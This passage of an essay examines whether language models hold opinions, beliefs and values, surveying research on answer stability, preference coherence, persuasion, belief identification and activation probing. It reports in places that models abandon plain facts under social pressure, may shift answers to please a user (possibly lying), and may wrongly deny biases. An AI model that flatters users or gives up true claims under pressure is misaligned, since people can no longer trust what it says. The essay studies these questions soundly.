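Role play does not show that nobody holds the view, though. An actor has his own opinions outside his role, while a language model may have none apart from the characters it plays. An interpretationist could still say that the character has opinions if it behaves consistently enough, and developers use post-training partly to make the assistant character consistent.

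### Being undecided

A person who says "I have no opinion" about two poems may mean that she hasn't made up her mind. Rosa (2026), in *Can machines be uncertain?*, asks what it would take for a machine to be undecided in this way. He distinguishes uncertainty in the information a system has from the system's own uncertainty. For example, a man may be completely sure that there are intelligent aliens on some distant planet, although his evidence leaves the question open. Or he may doubt that he can learn Italian, although his evidence shows conclusively that he can.

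Rosa argues that a probability stored in a machine amounts to the machine's own uncertainty only if it has the right effects. Suppose a medical program stores a probability of 0.9 that a patient has a certain disease. If someone asks whether the patient is free of the disease, the program should answer with a probability of 0.1. If it also gives a second, independent claim a probability of 0.8, it should give 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to both being true.

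A model asked which of two poems is better might give "first" a probability of 55 per cent and "second" 45 per cent. These numbers may only reflect likely disagreement among critics, rather than indecision in the model. If the model prints "the first is clearly better" whenever "first" is sampled, it takes a firm stance despite the near-even probabilities. An undecided reader would hedge, or ask to see the poems again before choosing.

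Rosa also describes a student who knows that there are eight planets but can't yet name any of them. The student can wonder which is the largest without having any degree of confidence in "Jupiter". A machine might likewise be undecided about a question without assigning probabilities to the possible answers. Being undecided is an attitude with or without such probabilities, so a chatbot that really was undecided about the poems would be unlike the calculator, which has no attitude to them.

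### The case for machine belief

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT has beliefs and desires much as people do. They start from the everyday observation that it answers questions and makes suggestions. In their view, these abilities require others, so a system that answers a question must understand it, and a system that understands it must also have beliefs, desires and other mental states.

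They reply to critics who call ChatGPT "just autocomplete" that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it does not follow that he is just a basketball player, and that a van Gogh is both pigment suspended in oil and a great painting. They also reject the argument that a system that makes bizarre mistakes has no mind, because small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, yet nobody doubts that they have thoughts and desires. These are good replies to Weizenbaum, since a machine that calculates might do other things by calculating.

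Their starting point, that ChatGPT answers questions, is harder to accept. If "answering" implies understanding, a sceptic will deny that ChatGPT does it. If it doesn't, a calculator also answers "what is 17 × 23?", and nobody credits a calculator with beliefs. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, report that Cappelen and Dever reply to the comparison with ELIZA by arguing that the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA but not with a language model. Freire and colleagues respond that better performance may only strengthen the illusion. They are right that an impression can last without being correct, but a system that copes with thousands of unfamiliar questions gives us more to explain than ELIZA did.

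*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) draws another kind of evidence from names that models invent. Suppose a chatbot calls the pattern in the second poem "tide rhyme" and keeps using the phrase correctly. No earlier writer gave the phrase that meaning, so the chatbot can't simply be passing on someone else's usage, as a library does. The paper argues that beliefs and intentions explain such behaviour more easily than the details of the program do. Anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should therefore be somewhat more confident that models have beliefs.

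Goldstein and Levinstein start instead with what happens inside the network. One of their main examples is a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model never saw a board or the rules, but the researchers trained probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they altered the activations to change the state of a square, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. Another version, trained on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves, did equally well on games that began with the fourth.

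This is strong evidence that the model represented the board and used the representation. It is not yet evidence of belief, because most theories also require beliefs to guide action towards goals. Goldstein and Levinstein find some support for such guidance in coding agents, which divide a task into parts, follow a plan and revise it when something fails. But the user sets an agent's goals, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence for beliefs and desires is suggestive but not decisive.

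They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the case, because a small change in wording can produce very different behaviour. One possible reply they suggest is that each conversation is a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that a single stable aim, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different answers, in which case some of them would be lies.

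Suppose an editor asks a chatbot to compare two poems, and it prefers the second on Monday and the first on Tuesday. It could be like two critics with different tastes, or like one flatterer who may have no view of either poem. The editor could test this by hinting in each conversation that she likes the poem it didn't choose, since a critic would need a better reason than that to change the verdict.

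## Testing machine opinions by their stability

Researchers have tested the stability of chatbots' answers on political questionnaires, moral choices and plain facts. Most of these experiments use some version of the same behavioural test, which counts a system as holding a view if its answers stay the same when questions are reworded, are consistent with each other, and change only for relevant reasons. An editor does a small experiment of this kind when she hints that she likes the poem a chatbot rejected, to see whether it will switch. The test can be run without settling what a belief is or whether the system has feelings.

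Suppose an editor asks a chatbot which of two poems is better and it picks the second, then she asks which is worse and it picks the second again. Those answers come from the wording of the questions, not the quality of the poems. If the chatbot prefers poem A to B, B to C and C to A, it can't be reporting a ranking, because a ranking can't be circular. If it drops its verdict because the editor sounds disappointed, it is responding to her mood rather than to the poems.

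The calculator that prints "this poem is good" also fails the requirement that answers change for relevant reasons. Its answer stays the same however the question is worded and never conflicts with another answer, but it would print the same words about a shopping list.

People meet these conditions only in part. Donald Rugg reported in 1941 that 54 per cent of Americans who gave an answer would "forbid" public speeches against democracy, while 75 per cent would "not allow" them. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky got some people to make circular choices between gambles, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, such as whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, their answers changed so haphazardly that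 he concluded most of them had no opinion and had picked an answer to satisfy the interviewer.

Researchers treated instability as a sign that a person had no opinion long before they applied the test to machines. But someone whose answer changes when a question says "forbid" instead of "not allow" may still have a view about free speech. The conditions for having an opinion therefore have to be matters of degree, and the fairest standard for a machine is how stable people's answers are on the same questions.

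### Political questionnaires

Much early work on models' opinions used the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire that places people on a left-right axis and a libertarian-authoritarian axis. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that most earlier studies had forced models to choose one of the fixed answers. The models gave substantively different answers when allowed to respond freely. Their answers also changed with how the researchers forced a choice and how they paraphrased the statements.

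Some of this has an innocent explanation, since a person who ticks "agree" on a form may add many qualifications when given space. The effect of paraphrasing is harder to explain that way, but researchers still use questionnaires. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that fixed choices can't capture everything a model might say, but defends them as a workable basis for large comparisons. It also cites David Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on different political tests, which suggests that the lean isn't peculiar to one questionnaire. However, Rozado's other tests were questionnaires too, so they don't show whether a model would lean the same way when helping a user with a speech.

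*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), by Jared Moore and colleagues, reports more stability. The study compared models' answers across paraphrases, translations, related questions, and multiple-choice and open formats. Large models were fairly consistent, in some respects more so than people. They were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones such as euthanasia. The questions about Thanksgiving, one of the uncontroversial topics, also concerned values, so this difference is not simply one between facts and opinions.

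The values a model expresses can also vary with the length of its answer. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested pretrained and post-trained versions of five small models on 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. They inferred each model's values from the actions it chose, then asked for longer answers with the most important arguments first and inferred its values again from those. The two sets of values correlated only weakly.

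Post-training made the models in this study somewhat more consistent, whereas Moore's group found pretrained models more consistent than post-trained ones. The two groups used different models and measured consistency differently, so we can't safely conclude that post-training generally makes a model's views firmer or weaker.

### The dispute over coherent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied machine values using the idea of a utility function, which gives every outcome a number such that an agent prefers the outcome with the higher number. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They generally asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

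They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², and the chance that a language model picks *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the gap between the utilities into a probability. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then pick A over B, and B over C, about 84 per cent of the time, and A over C about 98 per cent of the time. If it usually picks C over A instead, no choice of numbers will fit.

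The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a circle, compared with the quarter expected if each choice were a coin toss. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. They concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

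The absence of circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, proves little by itself. A program that always picks the option with the longer description will never have circular preferences, although it values nothing. Rewording the descriptions could change its choices and so reveal the problem. Mazeika and colleagues ran this kind of check on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and each model ranked the outcomes similarly in seven languages and under several phrasings. They report no such checks for the other models.

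When a model picked option "A" whichever outcome came first, as GPT-4o did with a car and $3,000, the researchers treated it as indifferent between the two. This interpretation is reasonable, because GPT-4o did take the money when it rose to $10,000 and the car when the money fell to $1,000. But their calculation then records a tie where another researcher might see instability.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion about models' cultural values. They put 180 opinion-survey questions to five models and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, this often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of 15 countries. In another experiment, models rated job applicants' cover letters written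 in different cultural tones. Telling the models to explain themselves before giving a rating significantly shifted the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

Khan and colleagues also retested a result from *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others when they made it compare lives from 11 countries without a neutral answer, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison when they added that option.

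This result doesn't affect the main claim of *Utility Engineering*, that coherence grows with scale, because it concerns only one model and one topic. It also doesn't prove that GPT-4o is impartial. Mazeika and colleagues noted that the model may deny favouring any country if asked outright, and such a denial could be wrong, just as an employer can be wrong in saying that he treats all applicants alike. Still, it seems premature to say that GPT-4o holds a view about the worth of different nationalities if the ranking appears only when researchers remove the answer it would otherwise give. A task that doesn't ask for a comparison would provide better evidence. For example, researchers could have the model plan deliveries of a scarce medicine and check whether the same countries get priority.

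Both studies leave gaps. Khan and colleagues compared the effect of changing the format with differences between countries, but not with the effect of the same changes on people. Some of these changes might also be good reasons to answer differently, since someone who has to explain a rating may think harder about it. Mazeika and colleagues tested only post-trained chat models, so their results can't show how much of the coherence was there after pretraining.

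### What moves an answer

A system that never changed its answers would also fail the behavioural test. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) measured how far arguments move models on 107 disputed questions from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. They gave five models all of the questions and four others only the ten on which the first five had disagreed most. The questions were worded neutrally and came with no arguments, arguments for one side only, or a mixture.

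In 39 per cent of the combinations of model and question, the model took the same side at least 95 per cent of the time before reading any arguments. But arguments could have a large effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal every time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97 per cent of the time after reading only arguments against it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B always condemned the Affordable Care Act, the US health law of 2010, after reading only criticisms of it. When the researchers added a single argument in the law's favour, the model condemned it just 7 per cent of the time.

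Triedman and Shmatikov call this open-mindedness, but note that it also makes models easy to manipulate. They measured how far answers moved and did not assess whether the arguments justified the change. Their score gives the most weight to reversals after balanced arguments, which would often give a careful reader the least reason to reverse. Some movement was plainly not a response to reasons. For example, a small Llama model became 12 percentage points more favourable to banning TikTok after reading only arguments against a ban.

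In their tests, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control 83 per cent of the time when the prompt contained no arguments. It never refused when the prompt contained arguments, even equal numbers for each side. An undecided person might make up her mind after reading a few arguments, but she would be unlikely to do so every time. The refusals therefore look more like a learned reaction to a political question posed without arguments than a sign that the model was undecided.

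Stability varies among more recent models. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models a questionnaire ten times each, with 42 questions on topics such as human nature, knowledge and the source of morality. On average, two runs of the same model differed on 13 per cent of the questions, compared with 22 per cent for runs of two different models. Runs of Claude Opus 5 differed on only 5 per cent, but runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash differed on 21 per cent, almost as much as runs of two different models did on average.

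The other questionnaire measures whether people see the world as good, safe, enticing and alive. The models' average was below the human average on all four scales, and paraphrasing every item barely changed their scores.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues then tried to shift the answers without giving any arguments. A one-sentence system prompt such as "You are a tax accountant" had little effect on the models' answers about how good or safe the world is, but it changed many answers on the longer questionnaire. A prompt about helping clients evade taxes changed more of them. Becoming an accountant is not a reason to change one's view of human nature, but a model may treat the prompt as a request to answer in character.

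Role play is a less convincing explanation for how answers changed after long conversations. The researchers let two copies of the same model talk freely for 60 messages, then gave the model the questionnaires with that conversation in its context. Across the six models they tested this way, answers tended to move towards moral relativism, among other changes. Fewer answers changed when the context held only the opening instruction.

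Lopez-Sola and colleagues also compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The pretrained model's answers about how good, safe and alive the world is were within the normal human range. The post-trained model scored significantly lower on all three. They suggest that a model trained to expect harm in users' requests may come to describe a more dangerous world, but they could not test this with only one pair of models. If they are right, training meant to make an assistant harmless also changed its answers to questions unrelated to being an assistant.

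In June 2026, The Economist gave 25 leading models the World Values Survey, which covers social and cultural attitudes, and published the results under the headline "AI models' values are very different from most people's". This difference suggests that the models aren't just repeating what the average respondent would say. But it doesn't show that they hold those values, because answers chosen by rolling a loaded die would also differ from the average respondent's.

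### Withdrawing plain facts

If stability were the mark of factual analysis, models should at least hold firm on elementary facts. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk 16 models out of five such facts: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. Eight models were available in October 2025, and the other eight were their successors in February 2026.

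The researchers offered no evidence against any of these facts. They appealed to friendship and trust, raised general doubts about whether a machine trained on text can know anything, and used the models' concessions against them. Every model backed down in at least one conversation, and some even withdrew the claim that 2 + 2 = 4. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted for longer and often rejected the appeals to friendship, but they too eventually backed down under sustained philosophical doubt.

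These results are less dramatic than they may sound. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it suspended judgement, even if it never endorsed the falsehood. One failure in five attempts was enough to count, so we can't tell how common failures were. They also did not put people under the same pressure, and a philosophy student who has just read Descartes may also say she can't be certain of arithmetic.

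She probably won't count her change differently at the shop. Sokol and colleagues observe that none of the models took the obvious option of keeping a belief while admitting that they could not answer the argument against it. People often do this. Someone who can't find the mistake in Zeno's argument that motion is impossible will still walk to the door.

We can't tell facts from opinions by how stable a model's answers are. If a model withdraws "2 + 2 = 4", informed people still can't reasonably disagree about it. Models can also be steady on disputed questions. In Triedman and Shmatikov's study, all five models took the same side at least 95 per cent of the time on 21 such questions, including whether golf is a sport. A chatbot may be steadier about 391 than about two poems, but that only shows how firmly it gives each answer.

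### Moral performance and moral competence

A stable answer may also be mimicry learned in training. A company could train a model to say, in every language and however the question is phrased, that all lives matter equally, without the model weighing anything when it answers. Julia Haas and colleagues discuss this problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), where they distinguish giving morally appropriate answers (moral performance) from giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations (moral competence). Most existing evaluations measure only performance, so a model could do well on them by imitating discussions of similar cases in its training text.

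Haas and colleagues propose cases that a model has probably not seen before. In one, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. This looks a little like incest, but the usual objections to incest don't apply, so a model that condemns the donation as incest is probably reacting to the resemblance. Testers can also change one detail of a case at a time and see which changes alter the answer. They still need to decide which considerations are relevant. Haas and colleagues stress that moral standards differ between cultures and that a case usually involves several considerations at once.

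The same method would work for the editor's poems. The verdict should be affected if a dull word replaces the best word in a poem, but not if only the poet's name is replaced. Models have already done badly on a version of this test, in which swapping the labels "human" and "AI" changed their choices between texts far more than it changed people's.

If a model responded to the right details in hundreds of unfamiliar cases, I don't think mimicry would be much of an objection. Mimicry would describe how the model had learned to judge, and people also learn by imitation. No behavioural test could satisfy a critic who thinks that judging requires feeling.

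But moral competence is too strict a requirement for having an opinion. A juror who distrusts a witness because of the witness's accent still has an opinion of him, even though the accent is irrelevant. To hold a view at all, good or bad, a system should only need to give answers that depend in a regular way on the thing it is judging, or on what it has learned about that thing. A chatbot that always marked down poems by unknown writers might then hold a prejudiced opinion of those poems. One that always chose whichever poem came first would not, because its answer would depend only on the order of the poems.

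In the bridge example, the city could tell the chatbot that the lorry was blue, which should make no difference, or that a school bus will cross every morning, which should make the chatbot more cautious. But that caution could come from treating a collapse as more likely, because a bus is heavy, or as worse, because children would be on board.

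## Separating beliefs from values in a machine's choices and activations

The city could test why the chatbot is cautious by replacing the school bus with a lorry full of gravel that weighs the same. If the chatbot is more cautious about the bus, the likely reason is the children. But this conclusion assumes that the chatbot doesn't think children make a collapse more likely than gravel does. People make such mistakes, and a machine that learned from their writing might make them too.

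If we could separate what a machine believes about a bridge from how much it cares about the people on it, we would have found a line between factual and evaluative judgement in the machine. Researchers have looked for this line in machines' choices and in their activations.

### Different beliefs behind the same choice

In decision theory, a choice depends on the probability of each outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. Suppose a machine keeps a bridge closed, at a loss of 10 units. It might assign a collapse a probability of 0.002 and a loss of 10,000, or a probability of 0.004 and a loss of 5,000. Either way, the expected loss from reopening is 20, so the machine keeps the bridge closed and would reopen it if closure meant a loss of more than 20.

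The problem is general. Let P(*s*) be the probability that an agent gives to a state of the world *s*, and U(*a*, *s*) the utility of taking action *a* in that state. The agent chooses the action with the highest total, over all states, of

P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*).

We can replace P(*s*) with different probabilities P′(*s*), none of them zero, without changing any choice, as long as we also multiply U(*a*, *s*) by P(*s*)/P′(*s*). The P′(*s*) cancels, so every action keeps the same total. Economists call this the identification problem. Tsakas (2023) explains in *Belief identification by proxy* that even a complete record of someone's choices would not reveal which probabilities she held.

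In the bridge example, raising the probability of collapse from 0.002 to 0.004 halves the utility of every outcome in that state. Closure then loses 5 units of utility if the bridge would have collapsed and about 10.02 if it would have stood. The expected loss from closure is still 10.

### Assumptions that recover the probabilities

It seems odd that longer journeys should be less bad for the city because the bridge would otherwise have collapsed. The usual way to avoid the identification problem is to assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state, which rules this out. Bets can then reveal probabilities. Suppose a ticket costs 1 unit and pays 300 if the reopened bridge collapses. A machine that puts the chance of collapse at 0.002 should refuse the ticket, because it is worth only 0.6 to that machine. A machine that puts the chance at 0.004 should buy it, because it is worth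 1.2.

The assumption can be false, though. Tsakas discusses a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. She is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must put the chance that he stays paralysed at 10 per cent. But she might value a dollar twice as much if he recovers, because they could spend it together. Then her indifference implies a chance of about 18 per cent.

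Leonard Savage, who helped found modern decision theory, called the problem serious in a letter that Tsakas quotes, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Finding that state-independent utilities fit all of a person's choices doesn't solve it. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that other probabilities, with rescaled utilities, will fit those choices just as well.

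Tsakas's own solution is to ask about something else, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the husband has a 50 per cent chance of getting an experimental drug in a trial, and otherwise gets a placebo. His wife cares whether he recovers, but if he does, she doesn't care which he took, so a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases. We can offer her two bets, one that pays if he recovers after taking the drug and one that pays if he recovers after taking the placebo. Her choices show how likely she thinks it is that he had the drug, given that he recovers.

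Suppose this probability is 60 per cent, and similar bets show that it is 30 per cent given that he stays paralysed. If *p* is her probability that he recovers, then 0.6*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) must equal 0.5, so *p* is two-thirds. The method still assumes something about what she cares about, but this assumption is much more believable.

*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) mentions, without accepting it, the view that beliefs have meaning only within a model that separates them from utilities. On that view, there may be no further fact about whether the machine "really" puts the chance of collapse at 0.002 or 0.004. This is hard to accept about the wife, who can presumably tell her hopes from her expectations, but easier to accept about a machine that only opens and closes bridges.

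### Asking for the probability

A chatbot can state a probability directly. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), the researchers gave a model the evidence in a separate context, without mentioning any actions or payoffs, and asked how likely an event was. They asked five times for each case and averaged the answers. The city could do the same for the bus and the gravel lorry. If the chatbot gives a 0.002 probability of collapse for both, its extra caution about the bus seems to come from the harm a collapse would do.

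That conclusion depends on the chatbot basing its choices on the number it states, which it may not do. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical cases in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease, and in a separate context asked them to choose an action.

They then checked two conditions. The first is that, once we know the stated probability, the model's choice should not further help predict whether the patient is ill. If a model gives a hundred patients the same 30 per cent probability but orders treatment mostly for those who turn out to be ill, it must have used information that its stated probability left out. The second is that the model's choices should shift consistently in one direction as the stated probability rises. Neither check requires assumptions about how good or bad the model considers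 each outcome. Yamin and colleagues found that the stated probabilities left out some information, but not much in the strongest models.

A model could still pass both checks while consistently exaggerating small probabilities. If its choices depend on a probability of 0.002 but its stated probability is 0.004, and it doubles other small probabilities too, the stated numbers carry the same information as the real ones and rise and fall with them. The checks therefore can't distinguish between the two descriptions of the machine that keeps the bridge closed.

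Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, made it easier to separate beliefs from values by telling models what was at stake. They used 500 cases from each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about probabilities and some about what to do. Some prompts gave a probability above which the model should act, and others implied the same threshold by stating how bad each kind of mistake would be or by giving betting odds. For example, if missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, the model should act once the probability passes one third.

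Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. The stated probabilities were also fairly good measures of the inferred belief. Weaker models were harder to predict, especially when a question framed the stakes in a way not used to fit the predictions.

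There is good evidence that capable models act on something like a probability when a user supplies the values. That evidence doesn't show what values they use when nobody supplies any. If we trust a stated probability, though, we can infer from a chatbot's choices how heavily it weighs a collapse.

### Agents that make mistakes

All of this assumes that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. They show that any reward function can explain any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. Several descriptions would fit a machine that keeps a damaged bridge closed:

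- It wants to protect people and plans sensibly.
- It wants people to be hurt but always chooses the worst way to achieve its aims.
- It wants nothing and keeps the bridge closed out of habit.
- It wants only to perform exactly the actions that it performs.

Most people would choose the first description because the others seem contrived. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not favour it. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Turning the sensible description into the perverse one takes little more than two minus signs, one for the wants and one for the planning, so the two are about equally simple. The description in terms of habit may be simpler than either, because it leaves out what the agent wants and where it tends to go wrong. (This last claim rests on informal arguments, and all these comparisons depend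 on choosing a reasonable programming language.)

To infer what someone wants, we therefore need assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People often agree about what a stranger is trying to do, so they must share many of these assumptions. It is less clear that we can apply them to machines. A person who leaves a bridge closed almost certainly doesn't want a disaster, but we know this partly because we know a lot about people.

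Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", but the comparison is rather loose. A machine's values are facts about the machine, even if its behaviour does not reveal them, and we could know them without knowing what anybody ought to do. Behaviour also isn't the only evidence of those values, since an engineer who examined the machine's internals might find the part that compares outcomes and see whether it picks the best or the worst.

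### Programs with separate parts

Some programs are easy to analyse because they store beliefs and values separately. A world model, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, consists of possible states, possible actions, a starting state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and the action taken. It contains no rewards, which come from a separate function that gives each action in each state a number. A satnav works roughly like this if it stores the roads and expected travel times in one place and the driver's dislike of tolls in another. A bridge program with this design could store its forecast, 0.002, in one file and its value judgement, 10,000, in another, and the city could change the second number without affecting the forecast.

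The labels on the files may be wrong, though. A cautious programmer who believes the chance of collapse is 0.002 might enter 0.004 as a safety margin, which is the mistake Douglas warns against. The city could check by testing what changes each number. A new scan of the steel should change the probability, while replacing gravel with children of the same weight should change only the cost.

Language models don't store beliefs and values in separate files. Developers often train a separate reward model to score replies during post-training, but the finished chatbot doesn't normally use it to answer. The chatbot uses the same weights to complete factual sentences about the months and judgements about poems. Any separation between beliefs and values would have to be in how the network uses those weights, which is why researchers study its activations.

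### Looking for truth in the activations

Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's activations whether a statement it is processing is true. They usually look for a direction along which true statements lie further than false ones. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler showed that one direction is not enough. Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, so a probe that works on "Madrid is in Spain" may fail on "Madrid is not in France". *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* adds that, in small models, a single direction misses more of the available information when the model has learned fewer of the facts.

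*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports better results. Its probes were trained on simple statements but also worked on logical variations and on answers to questions. The paper warns, however, that the probes may not measure truth. Models learn largely by imitating human writing, so a probe might instead detect, for example, what people would normally say.

### One axis for good and true

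A study of eight models suggests that language models may not separate judgements of fact from judgements of value at all. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, gave the models 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", covering 40 topics. The models either chose between supporting and opposing each statement or rated their support from 0 to 9.

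Most of the analysis concerns Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Lu and colleagues recorded its activations just before it answered. Using 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about half, they found the direction along which the activations varied most. At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26.3 per cent of the variation, and a statement's position along it correlated with the model's support at 0.892. No other direction in the analysis came close. The direction was similar whether the model chose an option or gave a rating.

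They then found similar axes for other tasks, such as judging whether 80 words, including "gain" and "loss", were positive or negative, and judging simple claims about the alphabet, such as that *a* comes before *b*. The words' positions on their own axis and on the value axis correlated at 0.964. The correlation was 0.995 for the alphabet claims and 0.988 for sums such as "1 + 2 = 4".

To find out whether the axis affected answers, Lu and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of the axis to its activations. This made the model more or less supportive of the value statements and changed whether it called news headlines positive or negative. Steering also changed the model's choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana".

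Steering also changed the reasons the model gave. When Lu and colleagues pushed it to agree that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that *i* comes before *h*. On a question about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences when pushed towards "no" and how they are related biologically when pushed towards "yes". On open questions, such as whether aliens have visited Earth, it could argue for either side. Its arguments got worse as the push became stronger. Even so, another model still judged 66.7 per cent of them sound at the strongest push towards opposition, and 36.7 per cent at the strongest push towards support.

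### What the axis tracks

The correlation of 0.995 compares the positions of the alphabet claims on the value and truth axes, not the axes themselves, which correlate at only 0.640. The value and word axes correlate at 0.556. The positions can match more closely than the axes because the claims fall into two groups, which the model answers with "right" and "wrong". If the groups are far apart, many different directions will separate them and put the claims in nearly the same positions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) therefore measures both the angle between truth directions and how well a probe from one task works on another.

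A correlation of 0.640 is still a lot in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions would have almost none. The results for the alphabet claims varied among the eight models:

| Model | Positions on the two axes (correlation) | The axes themselves (correlation) | Predicting the model's answer | Predicting the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.999 | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.719 |
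| Mistral 7B | 0.947 | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.887 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.660 | 0.986 | 0.916 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.741 | 0.382 | 0.969 | 0.748 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.950 | 0.511 | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.995 | 0.640 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.994 | 0.526 | 0.978 | 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.988 | 0.606 | 0.938 | 0.999 |

The last two columns show how well positions on the axis separate the claims, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In all of the eight models except the largest, the axis predicted the model's own answer better than it predicted the truth. Gemma is the clearest case, because it got only 51 per cent of the claims right and the axis predicted its answers perfectly.

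"Truth" is therefore probably the wrong name for what the axis tracks, and Lu and colleagues use the word "assent". The axis may simply represent agreement. A person may agree both that Madrid is in Spain and that cruelty is wrong, but that doesn't make the first claim evaluative or the second factual. The axis may even represent little more than the fact that the model is about to give a favourable answer, such as "support", "positive" or "right". It can't represent only a particular word, since the models answered with letters in one task and numbers in another.

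Researchers could test whether the axis tracks agreement or goodness by asking a model whether it is right that "loss" is a negative word. The activations should lie towards the positive end if the axis tracks agreement and towards the negative end if it tracks goodness.

Lu and colleagues expect the axis to have little effect on a plain calculation such as "3 + 8 = ?", where the model has nothing to accept or reject. If they are right, a model could calculate that 17 × 23 is 391 with little use of the axis, but use it when asked whether 391 is prime. The axis would then distinguish judging from calculating, rather than values from facts. They did not test aesthetic judgements, so we don't know whether the axis would also affect a choice between two poems. All eight models they tested were post-trained, and they ran the tests themselves.

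### Kinds of value that interfere

If a model used one signal for every kind of good, its moral judgements might affect unrelated judgements. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found this effect in some models. They wrote sentences about 17 actions, from very good to very bad, and made four versions of each with more and more grammatical errors. People's morality and grammar ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. The correlation was 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.39 in the much larger Qwen2.5 72B. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the smaller model gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a correct sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water.

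The effect went in one direction, because the models' moral ratings hardly depended on grammar. The large closed models did not confuse morality with grammar, so not all language models show this effect.

Cho and colleagues found a similar effect with money. They added an object to each sentence, such as a $25 or a $7,500 watch on a nurse's wrist, and asked models to rate the sentence's economic value. Qwen2.5 7B's answers correlated at 0.73 with how moral the action was, and much less with the price of the object. GPT-5.4 nano, a small closed model, also showed the effect, at 0.46. But "the economic value of a sentence" is a strange thing to rate, and they did not ask people to do it. Some people might also give a high value to a sentence about donating a kidney, regardless of the watch's price.

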